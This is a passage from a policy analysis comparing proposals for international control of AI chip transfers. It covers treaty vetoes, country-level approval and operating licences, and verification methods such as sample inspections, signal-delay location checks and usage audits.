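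Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit their limits on training. A training run of more than 10²² operations would need permission, and one of more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
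| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Someone with 16 chips could train a small model without permission but would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the prohibited level. The limit would affect few hobbyists, since individuals rarely own that many H100s.

Enforcing such a low limit would be hard. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet a hidden site of 1,000 H100s could exceed the prohibited level in less than two weeks, as the table shows. Scher and colleagues still think members might eventually need to lower the limit to eight chips.

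Each member would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit its first register. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. Updating the register every 90 days would be too slow on its own, because 10,000 H100s could perform about 77 times the prohibited number of operations between updates. The draft therefore relies on transfer notices to record changes as they happen and on continuous monitoring at the declared sites.

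The notice rule covers any planned transfer of AI chips and sets no minimum quantity, so someone selling a single H100 might need international permission. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, because they explain in their notes that they decided against formally registering every such sale. Requiring notice only above 16 chips would solve the problem but would let a seller split 10,000 chips into 625 parcels that nobody had to report. The draft prohibits splitting up clusters to avoid the limit, but the authorities would still have to recognise that the parcels belonged together.

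### Two governments with a veto

Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions without giving a reason. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so an exporter could have the technical body's approval and still not know whether it was final.

A small change would turn this part of the draft into a non-objection procedure. For example, the technical body could approve a transfer within ten days, and the chips could leave four days later unless the United States or China objected. The reformed Iraq procedure had a similar structure.

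The veto would cover more than export controls do, because the notice rule also applies to transfers within a country. China could stop Amazon from moving chips between two of its American data centres, and the United States could do the same to Alibaba in China. Neither government would find this easy to defend at home. Scher and colleagues argue that each country will otherwise suspect the other of hiding chips, which could destroy the agreement. Their argument supports telling the other government about domestic transfers more than it supports letting that government forbid them, since an inspector can count chips in a new building as easily as in an old one.

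A state has little recourse against a veto. It can raise a concern with the government that used the veto and then ask the Council for help. But the Council acts by consensus, so that government could block any remedy. By contrast, the UN Security Council can overrule an elected member's objection in a sanctions committee.

Other members of the agreement have no vote, though the Council can invite some of them to its discussions or admit them as full members. Scher and colleagues reply that their design reflects which countries have the most power over AI, and that a small Council can act faster. The earlier voting model partly supports them. In that model, adding the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would make exporters lose more ordinary sales, but it would also stop more risky ones.

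The cost of delay depends mostly on how long the decision takes, and there is no deadline for it. Suppose the 10,000 chips cost $312 million and lose their value evenly over four years. Each day in a warehouse then costs about $214,000. Fourteen days would cost $3 million, but the exporter could avoid this by giving notice while the factory was still making the chips. A six-month wait for a decision would cost about $39 million, an eighth of the purchase price.

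Scher and colleagues list losses to industry and financial markets among the downsides of their plan, along with the end of America's lead in AI. They consider these losses worth accepting because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. A government that thought the risk was much smaller, or that a ban would not reduce it, would have little reason to accept a Chinese or American veto over its companies' chips.

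### Can Taiwan take part?

Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips. But China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and would be unlikely to let it sign the agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one Taiwan has for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but considers itself bound by its principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

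This would be a good model for inspections, but it leaves a problem with trade. If the agreement treated Taiwan as an outsider, a sale of lithography machines to TSMC would start from a presumption of denial. If it treated Taiwan as a member, the sale would need the Council's consensus, so China could block it and slow the growth of Taiwan's most important industry without breaking any rule.

Taiwan would probably want a guarantee that its existing factories could replace worn-out machines. The United States would have reason to support this, since American companies depend on the chips they make. A side agreement would also have to require Taiwan to notify the technical body of its exports, because the draft requires this only of members.

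### Approving countries instead of shipments

A committee could decide which countries may import advanced chips instead of reviewing individual shipments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would work this way. It is modelled on the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with the IAEA's safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the most advanced AI, and members of the agreement would withhold large quantities of the best chips from countries that didn't meet those safeguards.

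To qualify, a country would have to regulate its AI developers in line with the agency's safeguards and track its advanced chips. Its companies could then import chips without asking an international body about each order. A country that did not qualify could reapply after changing its rules.

Belfield thinks only a few supplier states need to participate actively in the agreement: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips are each dominated by a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would also affect little ordinary trade. By one estimate, to which Belfield contributed, the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

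He would introduce the system in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and companies report transfers to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
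4. Members stop selling large numbers of advanced chips to countries that do not take part in the agency's system.

Reporting would therefore begin well before members jointly decided who could buy chips. This order is practical because members would need reliable records to judge whether a country was complying.

The least developed part of Belfield's proposal is how to decide whether a country complies. It does not specify who would decide, or by what vote. If all the suppliers had to agree, any one of them could keep a country out for commercial or diplomatic reasons. If each supplier judged for itself, the Netherlands might approve a country that Japan had rejected, and suppliers would again be undercutting one another.

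Deciding by country would take much less work than reviewing each shipment, but it would be less precise. Approval for Malaysia would cover both a careful Malaysian data-centre operator and one that secretly resold its chips. The reseller could be detected only after delivery, through the random audits, while a committee reviewing each shipment could at least try to identify it beforehand.

Belfield answers several objections, including that excluding countries gives buyers a reason to smuggle chips. He accepted this in 2024, but replied that existing controls already create that incentive and that most assessments found the diversion to be small. His reply is less reassuring now, because by November 2026 the United States considered the risk of diversion high enough to require licences for five more countries.

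He also expects complaints that the agreement would unfairly divide the world into countries allowed to have a powerful technology and countries forbidden to, as critics say of the NPT. He answers that American export controls already affect the whole market and will probably continue. This is a reason to prefer his system to the existing one, since a country would at least know how to qualify, but it doesn't show that excluded countries would consider either system fair.

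China is the hardest case. Belfield argues the agreement would offer it a way to regain access, whereas the 2024 controls simply cut it off. But he also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Beijing would then have to let its rivals judge its AI regulation. Since January 2026 China has also been able to obtain H200s through case-by-case American licences, so the agreement would have to offer it something better.

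The smaller group of chip-supplying states that Just Security proposed could jointly approve destination countries, or its members could notify one another of large sales and allow a few days for objections. Members that already trusted one another's licensing offices could combine the two by requiring notice only for sales to countries they had not approved.

### Approving use after delivery

Approval could also continue after the chips arrive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body give each chip a limited budget of operations. Once the chip had used up its budget, its owner would need a new licence to keep using it. The regulator could stop a dangerous project by refusing to renew its licences, even years after the chips left the factory.

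Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also discuss operating licences from an international regulator. They point out that the regulator might not need to know where a chip was, because it could control the chip remotely. They would still combine several methods, including a registry in which chip owners recorded each sale and the chips' new location. A registry like this requires no new technology, and they think governments with enough political will could set one up in less than a year, while secure operating licences would take longer.

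An unanswered request costs the applicant more under this system than under any of the others. A buyer who gets no answer before shipment can cancel the order or wait, but if a renewal request goes unanswered, the chips stop working after the data-centre operator has already paid for them, the building and probably the electricity.

Repeated approval also multiplies the chances of a refusal. Suppose that a licence lasts a month and each state with a veto refuses 5% of renewals, independently of the others and of its own earlier decisions. The chance that a data centre gets through a year without a refusal would be:

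| States with a veto | One renewal succeeds | All 12 renewals succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 54% |
| 2 | 90% | 29% |
| 5 | 77% | 5% |

A state that had approved an operator in January would usually approve it again in February, so the real odds would be better. But investors would still worry about a sudden political dispute. Longer licences would reduce that worry but make it harder to stop a dangerous training run quickly. A regulator could compromise by extending the non-objection principle from the sale of chips to their use, renewing licences automatically unless a state objected before they expired.

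### Ten thousand chips for the Gulf

The three designs differ in what triggers a decision and what happens without one:

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states, with the United States and China on the Council | Supplier states and countries that meet the safeguards | One national regulator or the members of a treaty |
| Trigger | Each planned transfer | A country's access to large numbers of advanced chips | A licence or computing budget running out |
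| Clock | 14 days' notice, no deadline for a decision | None specified | Set by each licence |
| Meaning of silence | Transfer waits | Country remains unapproved | Chips stop working |
| Who can block | Technical body, United States or China | Not specified | Regulator |
| Override | None against a Council member's veto | Country can comply and seek reassessment | Not specified |
| Outsiders | Presumption of denial | No large quantities of advanced chips | Need the regulator's licence to keep using the chips |

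Suppose Nvidia wants to ship 10,000 H100s from Taiwan to a data centre in a Gulf state. The operator plans to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 and then rent out the chips.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the rules for the sale depend largely on whether the Gulf state is a member. If it is, it needs a declared facility that inspectors can reach. The technical body gets at least 14 days' notice and starts from a presumption of approval. American officials may support the sale because an American company designed the chips. China can still veto it, and the draft doesn't prevent China from using that veto to bargain, for example because Washington has just blocked a Chinese factory's order for lithography machines.

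If the chips arrive, the operator cannot train its model because that would take four times the permitted number of operations. It can run existing models for customers, and it can train models that take between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but only with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This rule also applies to customers who rent the chips, so the draft covers remote use, which a rule on shipments alone would miss.

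If the Gulf state is not a member, the sale would face a presumption of denial. Its companies could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the suppliers check whether the Gulf state has met the AI agency's safeguards, and no committee has to consider the shipment. In 2024 Belfield named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large chip importers that did not yet have effective regulation of frontier AI and might resent losing access. A country in that position would have to pass laws and build a regulator before its companies could import this shipment. They could then import later ones as quickly as Nvidia could supply them. The national regulator would decide whether the operator could train its model, and China would have no say.

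With operating licences, the chips could leave Taiwan as soon as the factory had finished them. The Gulf operator would register its ownership and apply for a computing budget. Its training run would need 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which the chips could complete in under five days at the efficiency assumed above. The regulator could grant exactly that amount and require a new application before the operator rented out the chips. But the operator would have spent $312 million on the chips before learning how much it could use them, so it would probably make a long first licence a condition of the purchase.

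The Gulf operator would therefore get its chips fastest under Belfield's agreement if it were an established buyer in an approved country. If it were a first-time buyer, it might get them sooner under the draft by Scher and colleagues, provided that its government had joined and neither Council member objected.

All three designs depend on someone being able to find out what happens to the chips after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing export controls also depend on this but don't provide the means. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think that checks that could be ready in about a year might also help monitor an international agreement.

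### What would poorer countries get?

Few poor countries could afford 10,000 H100s, but the rules would still affect them. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires authorisation to sell anyone outside the agreement a chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including chips for ordinary electronics. A country with no interest in superintelligence might therefore have to join just to avoid uncertainty about its supply of phones and car parts, though the draft does not specify whether the rule covers chips inside finished products.

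The Council's members would pay the regular budget, which would reduce the cost of joining. A new member would still need officials to search for covered clusters and monitor restricted AI research. The 120-day deadline would be easy to meet for a country with no large data centres but hard for one with many chips and a weak administration.

Belfield would apply his restrictions only to large quantities of the most advanced chips. The AI agency would also have a duty to promote access to AI and share its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. That duty would help only if the agency had money or computing time to distribute, and he does not propose an amount.

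Remote access is the usual answer to this objection. Scher and Thiergart want countries to concentrate AI chips in fewer places because this would make an agreement easier to verify. They argue that people elsewhere could still use the chips over the internet, as cloud customers already do. But a country that rents all its computing power depends on the goodwill of the countries that have the chips. For example, the draft agreement's notes suggest that members could also ban outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

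### Leaving with the chips

Any system that lets a country buy chips in return for good behaviour must plan for a country that stops behaving well. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, give up or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking machines under supervision.

A state that intended to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply. It could announce its withdrawal, expel the inspectors and start training the same day. The paper acknowledges this problem, noting that North Korea left the NPT to continue its weapons programme and that UN sanctions did not stop it.

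The proposal relies mainly on deterrence. Members could respond to a dangerous AI project with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The threat might deter a small state, but it would be less credible against the United States or China, the two countries with the most AI development.

Scher and colleagues also describe stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft:

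- The United States and China could each install switches that would permanently shut down the other's clusters.
- Chips could require continuing approval from several countries, which would stop renewing the licences of a country that left.
- Members could keep important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment.

The last option would make the Gulf shipment more attractive. If an American company's chips were in a Gulf state, the United States could not simply take them with it when it left the agreement. However, the Gulf state would gain considerable power over both sides and would need protection from anyone who wanted to seize the chips by force.

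Belfield relies more on the speed of technical progress, arguing that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations soon make them obsolete. A country that loses access to new chips therefore cannot stay at the frontier, in his view. This argument works well if the aim is to keep the country from catching up, but less well if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous capability, because better algorithms let old chips do more.

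Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, 10,000 chips could do two years from now what would take 90,000 today. Their draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms. This restriction would make stockpiling less dangerous, but many governments and researchers would find it harder to accept than any control on chips.

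### Starting with notice

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the full agreement soon. They sketch a hypothetical path that begins with the United States and China tracking chips and making limited declarations about them. The two countries would then notify each other in advance of their largest training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. Limits on training and the consolidation of chips would follow after negotiators had tested ways to verify them.

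Advance notice of chip transfers would fit in their early stages, which do not include it. Each government could check the other's notices against satellite images and company records before an agreement depended on them. Neither would need to give up control over its exports.

The two governments could also record which transfers they would have objected to, without blocking any. That would show how often they disagreed, which kinds of buyer worried them and whether they could explain their concerns within 14 days. If they objected to one sale in 200, a mutual veto would cost exporters little. If they objected to one in four, they would need to agree on clearer criteria before making objections legally binding.

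## How could approvals be enforced after the chips have shipped?

An approval means little unless someone can check that the buyer kept to its terms, and nobody knows how often buyers break them. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but says the exact volume is unknown. Most published figures measure something narrower, such as the sales in one criminal case.

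### What investigators have found

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the value of the servers at about $2.5 billion. At the H100 price used earlier, that would buy about 80,000 chips, eight times the imagined shipment, although a server's price also covers other parts. The charges are unproven, and a trial may not confirm the figure.

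The case matters for verification because inspectors did visit the site. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the men set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. An inspector who only counted the servers and checked their labels could have missed the substitution.

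In September, C4ADS, an American group that investigates illicit networks, described purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny (C4ADS, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* names the importer as Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, and reports that C4ADS traced GPUs worth $13.4 million. That would be about 430 H100s. Neither dollar figure estimates total diversion, since a large importer may have sold its chips lawfully and researchers can trace only sales that leave a record.

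Some chips are diverted before there is a finished product to track. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Checks on Nvidia's customers would not have caught this, because the alleged deception targeted TSMC.

The danger from smuggling depends on who gets the chips. Nvidia maintains that smuggling is negligible compared with China's own capacity to make chips, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. Even if that is true of the total, smuggling could still be dangerous if one developer got enough of the chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a single developer with 80,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in a little over a day.

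### Place, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald separate three things a regulator might want to verify: where a chip is, who controls it and what it is doing. A chip can pass one of these checks and fail another, for example when an approved data centre in Malaysia rents its chips to a customer that reviewers would have rejected.

Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that could be ready in about a year. Most could involve the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter or an independent auditor:

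| Method | What it measures | Who does it | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Whether contracts, shipping papers and warehouse logs agree | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Staff time, partly replaceable by software | Forgeries and later resales |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers and whether the machines work | Auditor or BIS | High, for labour and travel | Staged sites, undeclared sites |
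| Video inspection | The same things, through a camera | Auditor or BIS | Less than a visit | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Random return request | Whether a chosen chip arrives within 24 to 48 hours | BIS or auditor chooses, owner ships | Shipping, secure storage, trained staff | Convincing replicas |
| Signal delay | How quickly a chip answers a trusted server | Chipmaker sets it up | Under $1 million for chip software, $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Chips in transit or storage |
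| Customer checks | Owners, directors and links to restricted companies | Exporter or auditor | Staff and data services | Hidden owners, changes after the sale |
| Line-of-business check | Whether the declared use suits the customer | Auditor | Local expertise | Plausible front companies |
| Computing audit | How much computing each customer used | Cloud provider, then auditor or BIS | Access to private records | Work split among providers |

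They rate on-site inspections, return requests and signal delay as highly effective, and document tracing and line-of-business checks as weak. These ratings are their own judgements, not test results.

Document tracing is weak partly because of how the chips are sold. A few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Under US rules, Nvidia is responsible for what a reseller does only if Nvidia knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips, though it may not deliberately avoid finding out. The reseller is also liable under US law, but BIS may be unable to see a foreign company's records, so the paper trail can end at the point where diversion becomes a risk.

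Customer checks work best before a sale. An exporter collects the names of the buyer's owners, directors and main shareholders and compares them with US lists of restricted companies. Software can search corporate filings for hidden links, but this works only if the filings are complete. An auditor could later confirm that the exporter did these checks properly, and BIS could compare the exporter's reports with shipment records to find customers the exporter had left out.

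### How many chips must an inspector see?

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Suppose that a share m of the stock is missing and the inspector asks to see n chips chosen at random from the register:

probability of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 1% of the stock is missing and the inspector asks for 300 chips, the probability that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspection therefore finds a gap about 95% of the time. The size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 chips would do for a site with 10,000 or for a country with a million. Smaller gaps are much harder to find:

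| Chips missing from 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 finds a gap |
|---|---|
| 500 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |

To have a 95% chance of detecting that ten of the 10,000 chips are missing, the inspector would have to check about 2,600 of them. Whether a small shortfall matters depends on the purpose of the regime. A hundred stolen H100s would make little difference to an army, but running at half their peak 16-bit speed, they could reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in just under eight months.

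The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a fake. If 100 chips are missing and half the replicas fool the inspector, the chance of discovering that any are missing falls from 95% to 78%. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment is running, look for tampered labels and verify the identity of the staff who show them around. For stronger proof, a powered-on chip can identify itself with a secret cryptographic key that its maker built in.

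Honest operators can also fail the test. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 processors at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year. If it forgot to report a year's replacements, a sample of 300 chips would reveal at least one discrepancy 74% of the time. The regulator should therefore ask the operator about a missing serial number before imposing a penalty.

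BIS could use the same arithmetic without sending inspectors abroad by asking owners to return randomly chosen chips. It would pick serial numbers and give the owners a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring back a chip that had been moved to another country. Avellar and Grunewald think these requests would add little to the chip replacements that data centres already make, and suggest that BIS could lend owners spare chips.

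That seems right for a national programme but not for a single site. Three hundred requests spread across a country with a million chips would be few compared with about 4,500 ordinary replacements a year, but if they all came from one site with 10,000 chips, they would be more than six times its usual number. CSET considers signal-delay checks more robust than returning chips by mail or inspecting them on video, and would use physical inspections to investigate suspicious results.

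Inspectors who check a sample of registered chips cannot find chips that were never registered. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country. Chip inspectors would similarly need factory output figures, customs data and intelligence to judge whether the register was complete.

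Access can be a bigger obstacle than sample size, because inspectors can't check a random sample of 300 chips if they can't get into the building. In the year after the American computer law of 1997, officials completed only one check on the 191 computers that went to China.

### Timing a signal

Signal-delay checks do not require a site visit. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The server measures how long this takes. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

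Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond, and they have to make the journey twice:

maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server receives a chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. It is probably closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond, the chip could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

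That is precise enough for some borders. A chip that answered a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds could not be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. But the method could not distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen, on the mainland, because even with a round trip of one millisecond the chip could be 100 kilometres away. This wouldn't matter to BIS, which treats Hong Kong as part of China, but it would matter to a Chinese official who wanted to know whether H200s had entered the mainland without permission.

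A slow answer proves very little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or someone may be hiding the chip's location. The server can only report that it could not locate the chip.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, found this method less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Scher and Thiergart consider the theft of a chip's secret key the main security problem, because a thief could use it to answer for the chip from somewhere else. An attacker who controlled one of the trusted servers could also falsify its measurements. CSET thinks such weaknesses have received too little attention, but still expects the checks to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs.

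The chips also have to be switched on and connected to the internet to respond to a server. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could not have done so while in their boxes. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, so they would need inspections instead.

Signal checks are well suited to detecting the kind of deception alleged in the Super Micro case, since a dummy server can't sign anything. But the operator could claim that the real machines were switched off for repairs, so a regime would have to say how long a chip may go without signaling before someone visits.

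### From prototype to Nvidia's customers

Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators install on their servers and that uses network delays to estimate a chip's location. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with three generations of Nvidia chips, but only the two newest have the cryptographic check that confirms a chip is genuine. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest of the three, so they lack this check.

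On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) reported that the tool was monitoring more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia would also continue to check equipment at customers' sites. A sales executive whose company serves Malaysia told Martin that honest customers there were facing "an entirely new layer of compliance", but he was willing to adopt the software if it helped them get chips.

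Nvidia has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or penalties for customers that refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could withhold future chips, which would be a serious threat to a company whose business is renting them out, but Nvidia would also lose a customer. Because Nvidia profits from every chip it sells, it has a weak incentive to look hard for missing ones.

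### Who keeps the register?

Most of these methods require a record of where each chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of serial numbers and owners. BIS could draw random samples from it and look for patterns, such as the same serial number appearing in two countries. Each unreported foreign resale would make the register less reliable, so BIS would need other governments to cooperate.

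CSET wants one organisation to remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That organisation could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. If each new owner had to report on its own chips, the duty to report a diversion could fall on the company responsible for it. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time the signals, to avoid conflicts of interest.

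A regime with several members would need a more neutral arrangement. Neither China nor the United States would accept the word of the other's companies that data centres there still had all their chips. Each government could run its own servers near a foreign site and compare the results. A joint technical office could keep the register and answer narrow questions, such as whether a chip had left its approved country, without showing members a full list of each other's data centres.

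On-chip checks would protect commercial secrets better than inspections do. Scher and Thiergart point out that an on-chip check needs to reveal only a chip's general location, while an inspector has to enter the building. But governments would have to trust the chip.

Independent auditors could do much of the remaining work. BIS doesn't accredit auditors for this purpose, but Avellar and Grunewald think it should, because its budget is small and its technology is outdated. They say BIS would still have too few resources even if Congress provided all of the $450 million the administration requested for it in the 2027 financial year.

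If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, they would probably look for lenient ones. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random and repeating some of their checks. It already claims a similar power over the laboratories that test chips bound for China, and it can revoke their qualification.

### Measuring what customers do

A chip in the right place can still do prohibited work, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report how much computing each large customer uses. The provider would calculate:

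total operations = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days and ran them at half their 16-bit peak would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1.

The American rule of November 2026 limits the computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies at any one time, to the equivalent of about 758 H100s, rather than the total operations they perform. A customer with 1,000 chips exceeds the limit on the first day, even if the machines are idle, while one with 700 stays below it but could perform more operations in six months than DeepSeek-R1's training took. An auditor can check the limit on computing power from records of which machines each customer has, but checking a limit on total operations requires usage records for the whole period.

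Customers could divide their work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Privacy is a stronger objection to usage reporting than to location checks, because usage records could show a competitor or a foreign government when a company was training a new model. A less intrusive system would require reports only above a high threshold and send them to an auditor instead of to every member state.

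Even perfect records would miss some dangerous uses. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional computing power.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By early December it was one of three measures due to go into the pending defence bill.

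The current version would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. Earlier reporting described three ways to comply: facility inspections, statements by the company, or signals from the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). These options differ greatly in strength. If Commerce accepted a company's own statement as sufficient, a dishonest buyer could evade the requirement by signing another false document.

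There is a case for flexibility at first. CSET recommends that companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to make one compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, adds that on-site audits would accommodate data centres not connected to the internet. But unless a trial has an end date and a way to compare results, the cheapest method will become the standard.

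The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. "Untested" is a fairer description, because using the system on 100,000 processors that belong to willing customers doesn't show how well it works when owners try to deceive it.

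### Chips that need permission to run

All the methods so far can at best reveal a diversion. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in early 2027 that would make a chip work only while it has a valid licence, ynet reports. A licence of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a way to recognise the regulator's digital signature, and a counter that the owner can't reset.
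2. The regulator signs a licence that names the chip and allows it to run for a certain time or number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature and works until it has used up the licence.
4. The owner asks for a renewal, and the regulator can first check the chip's location, user or past use.
5. If no valid renewal arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes "offline licensing" to enforce limits on where chips may go and who may use them. The owner can load the signed licence file by hand, so the chip doesn't have to be online. A stolen chip would work only until its licence ran out, so a monthly licence would give a smuggler at most a month of use.

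Licences are technically harder than location checks because anyone who defeats the licence mechanism has an unrestricted chip, while someone who defeats a location check still has to avoid suspicion. The owner also has the chip and can spend years trying to break the mechanism. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible defence in which a secure processor controls the AI chip from inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research.

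More recent plans still don't rely on tamper-resistant controls. Scher and colleagues (2025) would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and develop those controls later. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites H100 prototypes, but these verify location, so they are not evidence that a licence would withstand tampering by a determined owner.

Nvidia opposes remote shut-off. In August 2025, shortly after Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of its chips, it said that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit such features (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that neither delay-based tracking nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch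 or a backdoor.

That reply is persuasive for tracking but not for hardware licences, which exist so that someone other than the owner can stop the chip. A licence would create a new target even if it were publicly documented and therefore not a secret backdoor. An attacker could disable a data centre by blocking its licence renewals, without breaking into a chip. A government could threaten to do the same in a trade dispute. A country that used the chips in its hospitals or banks would have good reason to refuse them, or to buy less powerful chips from a supplier that did not require licences.

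### Five signatures

Each licence renewal could require signatures from several states, to limit any single government's control over whether the chips keep running. A thief who stole one country's signing key could not forge a licence, and the United States could not secretly approve a renewal that China had refused. But if every state must sign, any one of them could still shut the chips down by refusing.

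The data centre can also stop by accident. Suppose none of the five states in the imagined shipment objects to the buyer, but each independently misses 1% of its monthly deadlines because of a backlog, a computer fault or a public holiday. The chance that all five states meet all 12 deadlines in a year is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, so the data centre has a 45% chance of stopping at least once a year.

| Signatures needed | Chance of an accidental stop in a year | States needed to block a renewal |
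|---|---|---|
| All five | 45% | One |
| Any four | 1.2% | Two |
| Any three | 0.01% | Three |

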